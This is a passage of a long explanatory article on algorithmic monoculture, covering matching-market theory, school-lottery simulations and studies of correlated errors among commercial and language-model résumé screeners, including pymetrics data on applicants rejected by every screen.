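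In the model, everyone who gets in goes to their favorite college because applicants' tastes are random. This is unrealistic, since if everyone wanted the same college, most would have to go elsewhere. To test the effect of this assumption, Peng and Garg simulated 1,000 applicants and ten firms with 50 places each, varying tastes from random to strongly shared. At every setting, firms got better applicants under polyculture, while applicants got places they ranked higher under monoculture.

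The third result concerns people who can't apply everywhere. Extra applications improve an applicant's chance of getting a place under polyculture, because each one is a new chance of a high score, but not under monoculture, because every college would see the same score. Applying to a US college cost up to $100 in 2022–23, and students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared application form, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

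Sending more applications can outweigh a difference in ability. If each applicant in the market of 25 colleges instead sends anywhere from 1 to 25 applications, with every number equally likely, the cutoff under polyculture falls to about 0.89. An applicant with a true value of 0.5 who applies to all 25 colleges then has a 95% chance of a place, while an applicant with a value of 0.8 who applies to only one has a 41% chance. Under monoculture, their chances would be 50% and 80%, however many applications they sent. Uneven access to applications therefore harms the colleges as well, because it weakens the main advantage of separate estimates. Peng and Garg conclude that colleges under polyculture have a reason to make sure applicants send similar numbers of applications.

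### Does sharing leave more people with nothing?

If the numbers of applicants and places are fixed and firms fill every place, sharing a screening model can change who is left out but not how many. In Peng and Garg's model, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 places, so 500 people get nothing whether the estimates are shared or separate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* makes the same point about jobs in general. This contradicts the usual worry that monoculture will shut more people out because someone rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them.

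This result differs from the earlier example of five employers, in which far more people failed every screen under a shared model, because each employer there kept the same rejection rate. In Peng and Garg's market, each college keeps the same number of places and adjusts its cutoff to fill them. With a shared estimate, each college has to make offers to 500 people, because all 25 colleges want the same people, most of whom will go elsewhere. With separate estimates, it makes only about 145 offers. The independence baseline also holds rejection rates constant, but firms with a fixed number of places would reject more people if they stopped sharing a model.

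*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* illustrates the argument with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person, one after the other. Suppose every ranking of the candidates is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possibilities, and C goes without a job in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs, and C goes without a job in 12 of them:

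- In six pairs, the first firm hires A and the second ranks B above C.
- In the other six, the first firm hires B and the second ranks A above C.

C's chance of having no job is therefore one third in both cases. Separate rankings make it less likely that both firms put C last, but C can miss out without being last on either list. If the first firm ranks the candidates A, C, B and the second ranks them B, C, A, both firms put C second and neither hires C.

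Whether monoculture is more likely than polyculture to exclude a whole group depends on how the models rank candidates. Imagine 100 candidates, ten of whom belong to a minority, and 90 firms with one job each. A single biased model could rank all ten last and leave the whole group without work. Ninety separate models are very unlikely to all rank the group last, but they could still leave out the same ten people without any of them doing so. If the rankings are random, the whole group is equally likely to be excluded under either arrangement. If every available model is extremely biased against some group, monoculture is worse. If no model is, only polyculture can exclude a whole group. The paper finds none of these assumptions clearly more realistic than the others.

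Sharing can still hurt a group if colleges agree more closely about its members than about other applicants. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, prove that a group's members are more likely to go without a place as different colleges' scores for them become more alike. This can happen even if every college treats the groups equally in its own ranking.

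In an extreme version, two equally popular colleges together have room for half of all applicants, who fall into two groups of equal size. Each college gives both groups the same spread of scores. The two colleges' scores are independent for the first group and identical for the second. Each college makes offers to the top 38% of each group. In the first group, 62% of applicants get a place, because those rejected by one college still have a chance at the other. In the second group, only 38% do. Someone who audited either college alone would find no disparity.

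Half of all applicants are still left out, as expected with a fixed number of places. Members of both groups also have the same 38% chance of getting their first choice, up from 29% if the colleges judged everyone independently. Applicants do best when colleges judge their group independently but all judge everyone else alike. The general proof assumes that cutoffs fall as scores become more alike. Castera and colleagues prove this assumption for two colleges and for larger markets with enough symmetry, and they use simulations for other cases.

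### When the number of places can change

The fixed-places argument fails if firms hire everyone who scores above a set threshold. Separate models then give each person more chances to clear a threshold, so more people get jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* accepts this but argues that the example assumes there are more jobs when firms use different models. It argues that, without evidence, there is no reason to expect different models to reduce unemployment substantially.

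The argument also depends on firms filling all their jobs. A stable matching guarantees this, but real firms can stop hiring before every job is filled. In the model by Baek and colleagues, firms that compete for the same high-scoring applicants make fewer hires, so more people go without work.

Loans are a clearer exception. A lender with enough money can approve everyone it considers a good risk, so approving one borrower doesn't mean turning away another. If lenders judge independently, more people will find a willing lender. Some of them will be people a lender overrated, who may not be able to repay. But if lenders all make the same mistake about a reliable borrower, that person can end up with no credit without anyone else getting a loan in their place.

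Interviews are another exception, even when the number of jobs is fixed, because one person can have several interviews. Suppose five employers each interview 20 of the same 1,000 applicants. If they share a ranking, 20 people get five interviews each and 980 get none. If they choose independently and at random, about 96 people get at least one. A shared ranking therefore increases systemic rejection, even if it doesn't increase systemic exclusion. How much this matters depends on what an interview is worth to someone who doesn't get the job.

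### School lotteries as a test

Some cities choose between something like monoculture and something like polyculture when they assign children to public schools. If a popular school has too many applicants with equal priority, a lottery decides who gets in. The city can give each student one lottery number for all schools, or a separate number for each school.

Many cities assign students to schools with a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each student first applies to the school at the top of their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the best priority and lottery numbers, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. The rejected students apply to the next school on their list, where they may displace someone provisionally kept. This continues until nobody has to move, and the result is a stable matching.

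Lotteries can show what happens to first choices and to the number of students left out, but not whether separate estimates select better applicants, because a lottery number contains no information about merit. Gautier, de Haan and colleagues (2015), in *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015*, ran both kinds of lottery 1,000 times on the real lists of 7,510 students entering secondary school in Amsterdam. Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026), in *Rules, Choice, and Chance*, ran similar simulations for 124,492 high school applicants in Chile. New York's figures come from 250 simulated draws on the lists of about 79,000 eighth-graders.

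| Students | First choice, one lottery | First choice, separate lotteries | Extra students with no school from their list under one lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, 2015 | 82.0% | 73.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| New York, 2006–07 | 40.8% | 37.9% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Chile, 2024–25 | 56.1% | 53.9% | 0.4 percentage points |

In all three places, more students get their first choice with one lottery than with a separate lottery at each school, as Peng and Garg's model predicts. With separate lotteries, a student who loses at their first choice may win at their second and push out someone who had put that school first. Amsterdam's actual 2015 assignment used separate lotteries, and 1,949 students missed their first choice. Gautier and colleagues found that 739 of them could have moved to a school they preferred by trading places with one another.

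The size of the effect depends on how much students compete for the same schools. Among Amsterdam students on the pre-university track, where demand was concentrated on a few popular schools, using one lottery instead of separate lotteries raised the share who got their first choice from 62.1% to 80.5%. For the same track in 2013, *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (de Haan, Gautier and colleagues, 2015) estimated a smaller increase, from 83.3% to 89.2%. But separate lotteries placed more students in one of their top two schools, 97.1% compared with 95.6%.

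In all three locations, slightly more students were left out with a single lottery than with separate lotteries, which gives some support to the worry about exclusion. The fixed-places argument assumes that people will take any place, but students list only some of the schools. Amsterdam's students listed just over five on average. With a single lottery, a student with a bad number can lose at every school on a short list while seats elsewhere stay empty.

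Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite a result by the economist Nick Arnosti that students with short lists are more likely to get a place under one lottery than under separate lotteries, while the reverse is true for students with long lists. This matches Peng and Garg's finding that extra applications help more under polyculture.

Gautier and colleagues also simulated partial sharing in Amsterdam, where each student had one lottery number for each cluster of similar schools, such as the city's specialist grammar schools. Under this system, 77.7% of students got their first choice, compared with 73.6% under fully separate lotteries and 82.0% under a single lottery.

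A single lottery gives the same students bad luck at every school, though it barely changes the total number left out. New York now gives each student one lottery number for all schools. In simulations of the city's 2024–25 admissions, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that 1.5% of the luckiest tenth of students went unmatched, compared with 44.1% of the unluckiest tenth. In the luckiest tenth, 71.8% got their first choice, compared with 13.3% in the unluckiest. The researchers had to generate the students' lists from published totals, so these figures are less certain than those based on real lists.

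New York's officials thought it would be fairer to give students a separate lottery number at each school. They changed their minds after simulations showed that more students would get a top choice with one number. Amsterdam also switched to a single lottery for 2016, according to *Reducing the role of random numbers in matching algorithms for school admission* (2016). Both cities accepted more concentrated bad luck so that more students would get their first choice. This tradeoff may be easier to justify for a lottery, which treats everyone alike before the draw, than for a screening model that keeps underrating the same kind of person.

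### What colleges share

Colleges relied on shared information about applicants long before they used screening software. Castera and colleagues note that a standardized test such as the SAT makes different colleges' assessments more alike. When the test is optional, colleges may agree more closely about applicants from groups that take it more often. By the theorem above, more members of those groups would then go without a place, if nothing else differed.

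The benefit of extra preparation can also depend on which tests colleges accept. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* describes a hypothetical case in which half of all colleges accept only the SAT and the other half only the ACT, a rival test. A student with the time and money to prepare for both can compete for places at all the colleges, while a student who prepares for one can compete at only half. If every college accepts either test, students can choose the one that suits them, but preparing for the second no longer lets them apply to more colleges.

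It is harder to say how much colleges' software makes them agree. Engler's count of enrollment vendors suggests that many colleges buy from the same few companies, but it doesn't show whether the companies' models give the same applicants low scores. Peng and Garg, like Castera and colleagues, assume different degrees of agreement and work out the consequences, but they don't measure agreement between real admissions offices. The next section describes how researchers have since tested some of Peng and Garg's predictions using language models as the evaluators.

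## Do different models reject different people?

Peng and Garg's case for separate evaluations assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent. The errors of real screening models may not be, even if the models come from different companies. Researchers have tested this by giving several models the same cases and counting how often they all fail on the same one. Shared failures are usually much more common than they would be if errors were independent. It is less clear what causes them and, in hiring, how many are really mistakes.

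### Shared training data and shared base models

Bommasani and colleagues ran early tests in 2022 using their ratio of observed shared failure to the independence baseline. A failure in these tests meant a wrong prediction rather than a rejection, so the researchers could check each one against a known answer.

One test of the effect of shared training data used records with several facts about each person. With US Census survey data, for example, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another predicted their income relative to the poverty line, and a third predicted whether they had health insurance. In one version, all three models learned from the same sample of people. In the other, each model learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same population.

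Models trained on the same sample made about as many errors as models trained on separate samples. But across three datasets and four types of model, sharing a sample generally increased the number of people for whom every prediction was wrong, though in some cases the number was as high or higher with separate samples. The difference shrank as the samples grew, because large samples of the same population are nearly alike.

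The ratio was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit that compared only racial groups would therefore have missed most of the effect.

Shared base models gave mixed results. In one test, models predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some of the models were adapted from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and others were trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs. The models trained from scratch had the most shared failure, whereas the component-sharing hypothesis predicts more among those built on CLIP. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so.

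The way developers adapt a base model also affects how often the resulting models fail together. Shared failure was higher when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its output than when they retrained all of it. They found the same pattern with the language model RoBERTa, although they could only compare groups because the datasets had no individuals in common. One method of adapting RoBERTa left 99.92% of its parameters unchanged, yet it led to about as much shared failure as retraining all of them. The amount of a base model that two products share is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will fail together.

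We can learn little from these experiments about the size of the effect in hiring. Each model predicted something different about the same people, whereas two employers filling similar jobs want to predict much the same thing. There is more reason to expect models to make the same mistakes when they have the same task.

### Commercial products that fail together

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied products that compete at the same task. They compared three products for recognizing emotions in faces, three for recognizing spoken commands and three for telling whether a text is positive or negative. The suppliers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. On all 11 datasets, all three products were wrong about the same item more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.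 Four of the datasets show the range:

| Dataset | Error rate, best product | Error rate, worst product | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 38.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Speech (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Text (YELP) | 4.3% | 48.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Text (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

In many of the datasets, when the most accurate product was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time. Someone who got a wrong result from the most accurate product would often have gained nothing by trying the others.

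The products changed between 2020 and 2022, so Toups and colleagues could also see who benefited when one improved. On average, items that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors an improving product could have corrected, but only 10% of its improvement. Most of the improvement came from items the other products already got right. For example, Amazon's error rate on the WAIMAI reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points in a year. Its product corrected 78 reviews that all three had got wrong, but it also made new errors on 78 reviews that both rivals were getting wrong, so the number that all three got wrong didn't change.

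People can make the same mistakes too. Toups and colleagues compared two models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign. The dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did, but the models' overlap depended on skin tone. Compared with what would be expected if their errors were independent, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often for patients with the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often for those with the lightest. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone.

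Models may fail on the same items because some items are harder than others. Ten people had labeled each image in one of the face datasets, and the products were more likely to all fail on images that people disagreed about. But they sometimes all failed on images that nearly everyone labeled the same way. On the skin lesion images, the two models' errors were almost exactly independent where both dermatologists were right, and overlapped where both dermatologists were wrong.

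Toups and colleagues calculated how much items would have to vary in difficulty for difficulty alone to explain the overlap in the commercial products' errors. About a quarter of the items would have to produce errors at roughly 3.5 times the overall rate, which they regard as extreme. They expect shared training data or base models to explain part of the overlap, but they couldn't test this because the companies disclose little about how they built their products.

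### Choosing the same wrong answer

Some screening products now use large language models, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models make the same mistakes. They began with multiple-choice questions, which show whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

The first set of answers came from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. The second set came from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that were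 both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture (the basic design of the network) agreed more. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and having the same architecture added about 8. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2 points. More accurate models also agreed more. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

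Buyers may have no way of knowing that two products are so alike. Text-unicorn, from Google, and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

But chance agreement may be too low a standard for good models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If two strong models can each rule out one absurd option on every question, leaving two wrong answers, they will pick the same one half the time when both are wrong, even if they guess independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Some of the extra agreement among accurate models could therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share.

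### Twenty models read sixty résumés

Kim and colleagues then tested the models on hiring. They took 60 résumés from public collections and 30 job descriptions from the freelance platform Upwork, divided equally among three fields: general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI scored each résumé against each job from 1 to 10, which gave 1,800 scores per model.

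In the simulated market, up to 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants its model ranks highest. If every firm uses the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms choose applicants independently and at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, get none. When the 20 firms used randomly drawn language models, about 20% got none. Applying to these 20 firms gave an applicant about the same chance of at least one interview as applying to five or six firms that choose independently and at random.

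The rate was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company, or when each used the latest model from one of the five companies. Both arrangements still left far fewer people without an interview than a single shared model did. So different models did reject different people, but much less often than independent models would have.

This 20% is not an error rate. If all 20 firms perfectly identified the best quarter of applicants, they would all correctly reject the other 75%. The pool also mixed applicants from three fields, while all the firms in a given market were filling the same job. When that job was in web development, every firm may have been right to reject many of the consultants.

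### Who gets the jobs?

Getting an interview doesn't guarantee a job, so Kim and colleagues also simulated a stable matching, in which 60 applicants competed for jobs at 30 firms with one opening each. This let them test Peng and Garg's predictions with real résumés and models. Because there were only 30 openings, half of the applicants went without a job under every arrangement.

As the theory predicts, applicants who got jobs ended up at firms they ranked higher when all firms used the same model, and this advantage shrank as the firms' choices became more independent. The same pattern appeared when a language model, rather than chance, determined which firms each applicant preferred.

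Extra applications also helped less when firms shared a model. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. Under a single shared model, they were only about twice as likely. In Peng and Garg's theory, extra applications bring no advantage under monoculture. The simulation probably still showed one because each firm had just one opening, so someone who applied to a single firm could lose the job to a stronger applicant who preferred that firm.

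The researchers tested which arrangement served firms best in a smaller market of 30 applicants and 15 firms, for which they had rated every résumé by hand. Among the markets that used language models, the highest-rated applicants were least likely to get a job when all firms shared one randomly chosen model, which also agrees with the theory. But firms did best when each used one of the latest models, even though these models' choices were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

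The likely reason is that the latest models were better. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 with the hand ratings, compared with 0.58 for all 20 models. The random draws included some poor screeners, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a correlation of 0.30. In this market, firms gained more from better models than they lost from having less variety. Measuring the value of variety itself would require comparing similar and dissimilar models of equal accuracy.

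### Agreement about fit, or a shared mistake?

The main difficulty with the résumé test is that the models are judged against human ratings. Kim and colleagues rated 450 résumé-job pairs by hand, using the same criteria they gave the models, and they acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. Nobody knows how the applicants would have performed in those jobs.

A model's error here is its score minus the hand rating. The errors of two models from different companies had an average correlation of about 0.65. But a mistake in the hand rating affects both models' apparent errors in the same way. Suppose a rater gives a 4 to an applicant who deserves a 7, and two models both correctly give a 7. Both models will appear to be three points too high. If the hand ratings are as noisy as the models' scores, this calculation will produce a correlation of 0.5 even when all the errors are independent.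 Much of the reported correlation could therefore come from the ratings. But if the raters had the same misconceptions as the models, the resulting errors would not show up in this measure.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, got around this problem by building pairs of résumés in which one applicant is better by design. They started with a résumé that met every requirement in a real job advertisement. Then they had a language model remove one to three of the required qualifications from it, or add one to three of the employer's preferred qualifications to it. The screening model could choose either applicant or decline to choose.

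When the résumés differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose the better applicant 83% or 90% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 87% and 93%. GPT-4o mini, which Kim and colleagues had counted among the latest models in their test, scored 50% and 59%. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right 98% to 99% of the time.

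Castleman and colleagues measured high-consensus errors and found that more than half of the nine models made the same error in about 13% of cases where the résumés differed in educational credentials and about 12% where they differed in soft skills, such as curiosity. For most models, though, over 80% of errors were failures to choose. An employer could pass those cases to a recruiter, so the better applicant could still get an interview.

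The method covers only comparisons in which one applicant has everything the other has and more, while real recruiters must often choose between different strengths. The models also did worse on real résumés, choosing the better applicant about 9 percentage points less often on average. Newer models clearly make fewer obvious mistakes, but this does not show whether they agree too much about difficult cases.

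### Newer models

The models in the résumé test by Kim and colleagues date from 2024 or earlier. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) ran a similar test with ten open models from ten companies, all released in 2025 or later. For each of 760 job vacancies in 76 occupations, the models chose which of two applicants to call for an interview. Each model made every choice 20 times, ten times with each applicant listed first.

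Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as rejected throughout the market if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant:

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants rejected by at least nine models | 5.6% | 17.3% |
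| Same rate, least affected demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Same rate, most affected demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Variation in choices explained by fit with the job | 9.3% | 16.5% |

If each model had chosen between the two applicants independently and at random, only about 1% of applicants would have lost with at least nine models.

To separate agreement about qualifications from shared bias, the researchers made eight versions of one applicant for each vacancy, changing the name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. Averaging a model's choices over all eight versions removes most of the effect of these signals. After post-training, the correlation between two models' averages rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their reactions to the demographic signals rose by only 0.092.

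Most of the new agreement was therefore about something other than race, gender or age. Bone and colleagues attribute it to the models getting better at identifying the stronger applicant. The stronger link between the models' choices and applicants' fit supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. They measured fit by how closely the wording of an applicant's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy, and this measure explained only about a sixth of the variation in the models' choices after post-training. The models could also agree more because they learned to make the same mistakes about qualifications.

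Bias affected which applicants were rejected everywhere more than it affected how many were. Among older applicants, whose graduation dates implied an age of 45 to 58, 20.1% were rejected by at least nine models, compared with 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favorable to older applicants. In the one model family that the researchers could follow through each stage of post-training, the stage that increased the bias against older applicants also most improved the model's ability to choose by qualifications.

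These results may not carry over to the largest commercial models. Bone and colleagues tested only models small enough to run on one graphics processor, and they used short profiles instead of full résumés. Evidence on stronger models comes from a different task, judging which of two AI-written answers is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the leading models were right 89% of the time on one benchmark, but the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42. If two models have that accuracy and correlation, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong nearly half the time.

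The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open-weight model was only 0.07. Using models of different strength may therefore reduce shared errors more than using equally strong models from different companies, but it also means relying on a less accurate model. The experiment doesn't show why the leading models made similar errors.

It is also unclear whether people would agree less than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Forecasts also have the same problem as the hand-rated résumés, since a surprising event makes every reasonable forecast look wrong in the same direction. People's errors can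 also overlap more than models' errors, as the dermatologists' did on the same photographs.

### When models disagree about the pass mark

In some résumé tests, models often disagreed. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models gave different final judgments on 39% of résumés. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) compared three other models on 463 candidate-job pairs, with three possible verdicts for each pair. All three models gave the same verdict on only 96 pairs (about 21%).

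In the second test, much of the disagreement came from how strict the models were. A small DeepSeek model judged 80.3% of candidates to be at least a potential match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 19.9%. Two models can disagree this much even if they rank everyone in the same order. If one passes the top 80% and the other the top 20%, they give different results for 60% of candidates. But the stricter model also rejects everyone the more lenient one rejects, so it gives no second chance to people the lenient model wrongly rejected.

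An employer can also remove this kind of difference unintentionally. If it ignores the model's pass-or-fail verdicts and interviews a fixed number of the highest-ranked applicants, as the firms did in the simulation by Kim and colleagues, only the ranking affects who gets an interview. Tests of those verdicts therefore don't show whether two models would help different people once employers choose their own cutoffs.

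### When one product disagrees with itself

A single product can also give the same person different results. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) describes trials of two recruitment products, Manatal and Talenteria. The campaign group created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, based on its own past job advertisements (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). Two staff members then submitted the same CV to every listing for their role.

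Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer's CV and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist's. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications a match of 28%, though the other two got different scores. In Talenteria's automated video interviews, a candidate who read out the same scripted answers in each session received scores from 4.9 to 6.0.

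Small changes in presentation can have a similar effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. When a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it chose.

Inconsistency makes a screening model less accurate, but it can also reduce outcome homogenization. When Privacy International set a rejection threshold of 6 on Talenteria, two of the ten identical legal officer applications scored below it. If an applicant applied to five employers that used Talenteria with the same threshold, and each application had an independent 20% chance of scoring below 6, the chance of failing all five screens would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the vendor instead scored the CV once and reused the result, as pymetrics did with its games, the chance would be 20%.

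Rescoring only helps people whose scores are near the threshold. All ten technologist applications scored well below 6, so that person would have failed every screen no matter how often the product rescored them. The example also assumes that the software applies its threshold correctly, but in the trial it didn't always do so. Several technologist applications scored 2.83, and the software moved only two of them to the rejected folder.

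Talenteria (2026) accepted that its scores may vary to some extent, but replied that qualified human reviewers may also judge the same CV differently. It added that it had since changed its scoring method and moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family. Such a change can alter applicants' scores at many employers at once, even if none of them has changed what it is looking for.

Both products also gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description than to the staff members' own, even when the ChatGPT version had placeholders where the candidate's degree should have been. The trial used CVs from only two people, so it can't show how common this pattern is. But unlike random variation, it would put the same applicants at a disadvantage each time they applied. Talenteria denied favoring AI-written CVs and said that a CV tailored to the job description may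 contain more matching terms. Any other product that rewards matching terms would tend to underrate the same people, whichever model it used.

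## Four million job applications screened by one vendor

The résumé tests described so far took place in simulated markets. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) followed real applicants from one employer to another. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications. People who applied to several positions failed every screen more often than they would have if the decisions had been independent. It is harder to tell whether this happened because the screening models repeated the same mistakes.

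pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block or change the findings. Just over half of the employers were in North America, and about half had annual revenues above $5 billion. The jobs ranged from warehouse work to finance and software development.

### From games to a recommendation

pymetrics doesn't evaluate résumés. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, and 12 of the games are the same for every position. The games measure traits such as processing speed, planning, trust, altruism and willingness to take risks. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that one game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons.

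To build a screening model, pymetrics has at least 50 people who currently do the job at the client firm play the games. It then trains the model to distinguish their results from those of other people in its database. Applicants score higher the more their results resemble the employees' results. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes the chosen employees as high performers, but the model compares them with the general pool of players, not with people who did the same job badly. The model may therefore pick up anything that distinguishes a firm's staff from other players, whether or not it helps them do the job.

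Each application gets a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means "recommend", and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the threshold. Some clients divided the recommended applicants into finer grades, but this did not change who fell below 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications, far more than recruiters could read. They did not see what recruiters did with the recommendations.

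pymetrics reuses each person's stored game results for 330 days, so someone who applies to a second client in that time doesn't get another chance to play.

### How often people failed every screen

Most people in the data applied to only one position, so they can't show whether rejections repeat. About 534,000 applied to two or more. Bommasani and colleagues report the share whom no position recommended for two groups:

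| Positions applied to | Applicants | Rejected by all | Rough expectation if decisions were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 35,712 | 10% | 3% |
| Ten | 522 | 4% | 0.02% |

The last column is calculated as if every position rejected the average 41.8% of its applicants, which gives an expected share of 0.418⁴ for four positions and 0.418¹⁰ for ten. Each additional application would then cut the chance of being rejected everywhere by 58%, but between the two groups in the table, the observed rate fell by only about 14% per additional application. The groups contain different people, though, and those who applied to ten positions may not be typical.

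*Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study*, a blog post by the recruiter placementist, objects that the data barely show people being rejected everywhere, since 84% of applicants applied to one position and only 0.02% applied to ten. The counts are right, and they mean that the 4% figure comes from only about 20 rejected people. But about 3,600 people failed all four of their screens, which is enough to show that the excess is real. The data also omit applications to employers that didn't use pymetrics, so someone who appears only once may have applied to dozens of jobs.

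### The independence baseline

Positions don't all reject the same share of applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues calculate the baseline from each position's own rate. Suppose a group of applicants all apply to the same k positions, and position j recommends a share sⱼ of them. If the decisions were independent, the share of applicants rejected by all k positions would be

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ).

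If three positions reject 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants and the decisions are independent, someone who applies to all three has a 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% chance of being rejected from all of them.

Real applicants choose different sets of positions. For N people who each apply to k positions, the researchers calculate the product separately for each person and take the average:

baseline = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − sⱼ),

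where the product for person i includes only the positions that person applied to. They use the same method to find how many people should get one recommendation, two recommendations and so on up to k. The resulting distribution, called the Poisson binomial, gives the number of successes in independent trials that have different chances of success.

The observed rate of systemic rejection was above the baseline for every number of applications. A chi-squared test, which measures how far observed counts are from predicted ones, gave a value of 18,481. If rejections were independent, the chance of a value that high would be below 0.1%. With this many applicants, even a tiny excess would be statistically significant, so the size of the gap is more informative than the test. For people who applied to four positions, the observed rate was roughly three times the rate expected under independence.

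### Identical models and similar ones

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that were each used by more than one employer, connecting 142 pairs of employers. Someone who applied within 330 days to two positions that used the same model got the same score for both. But very few applicants applied to two such positions at different employers, so identical models explain little of the excess. Most of it must come from different models that give similar weight to the same game results.

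An employer could also use one model for several of its own jobs. The data contain 1,746 positions but only 555 models, and the researchers count rejections by position, not by employer. A person who applied for two jobs at one company could be rejected twice by the same model, which would add to the excess without any sharing between firms. This was probably uncommon, since the average person in a random sample of applicants faced 1.23 different models, close to the average of 1.24 applications per person in the full data.

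### What if people applied more widely?

Ordinary hiring data can't show what would have happened if an applicant had applied elsewhere. But a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so Bommasani and colleagues could ask the company to run its models on people who had never applied for the corresponding jobs. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and obtained results from 495 models for 939 of them. The other 61 could not be scored because the company had changed its computer systems over the years.

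The applicant who passed the fewest of the 495 models still passed 52, or about 11%. So the models differed a good deal, even though they came from one vendor and used the same games.

Applying to 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers also simulated a narrower job search. For each person, they took the models that had screened that person and added every model that shared an applicant with any of them. For example, if a person had applied to a bank, and another of the bank's applicants had also applied to a consultancy, the person's set included the consultancy's model. The sets averaged 145 models. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how many people failed every model drawn.

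People had to be screened by 25 models before the rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Passing a screen only gets an application in front of a recruiter, so a person would need more than 25 applications to be confident of an interview.

The 0.1% is an average, and some people would need many more than 25 applications. If the applicant who passed 52 models chose 25 of the 495 at random, the chance of failing all 25 would still be about 6%. But real applicants don't choose at random from jobs that people like them have applied for, and someone with a good sense of which jobs would suit them might need fewer applications.

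### A comparison with invented applicants

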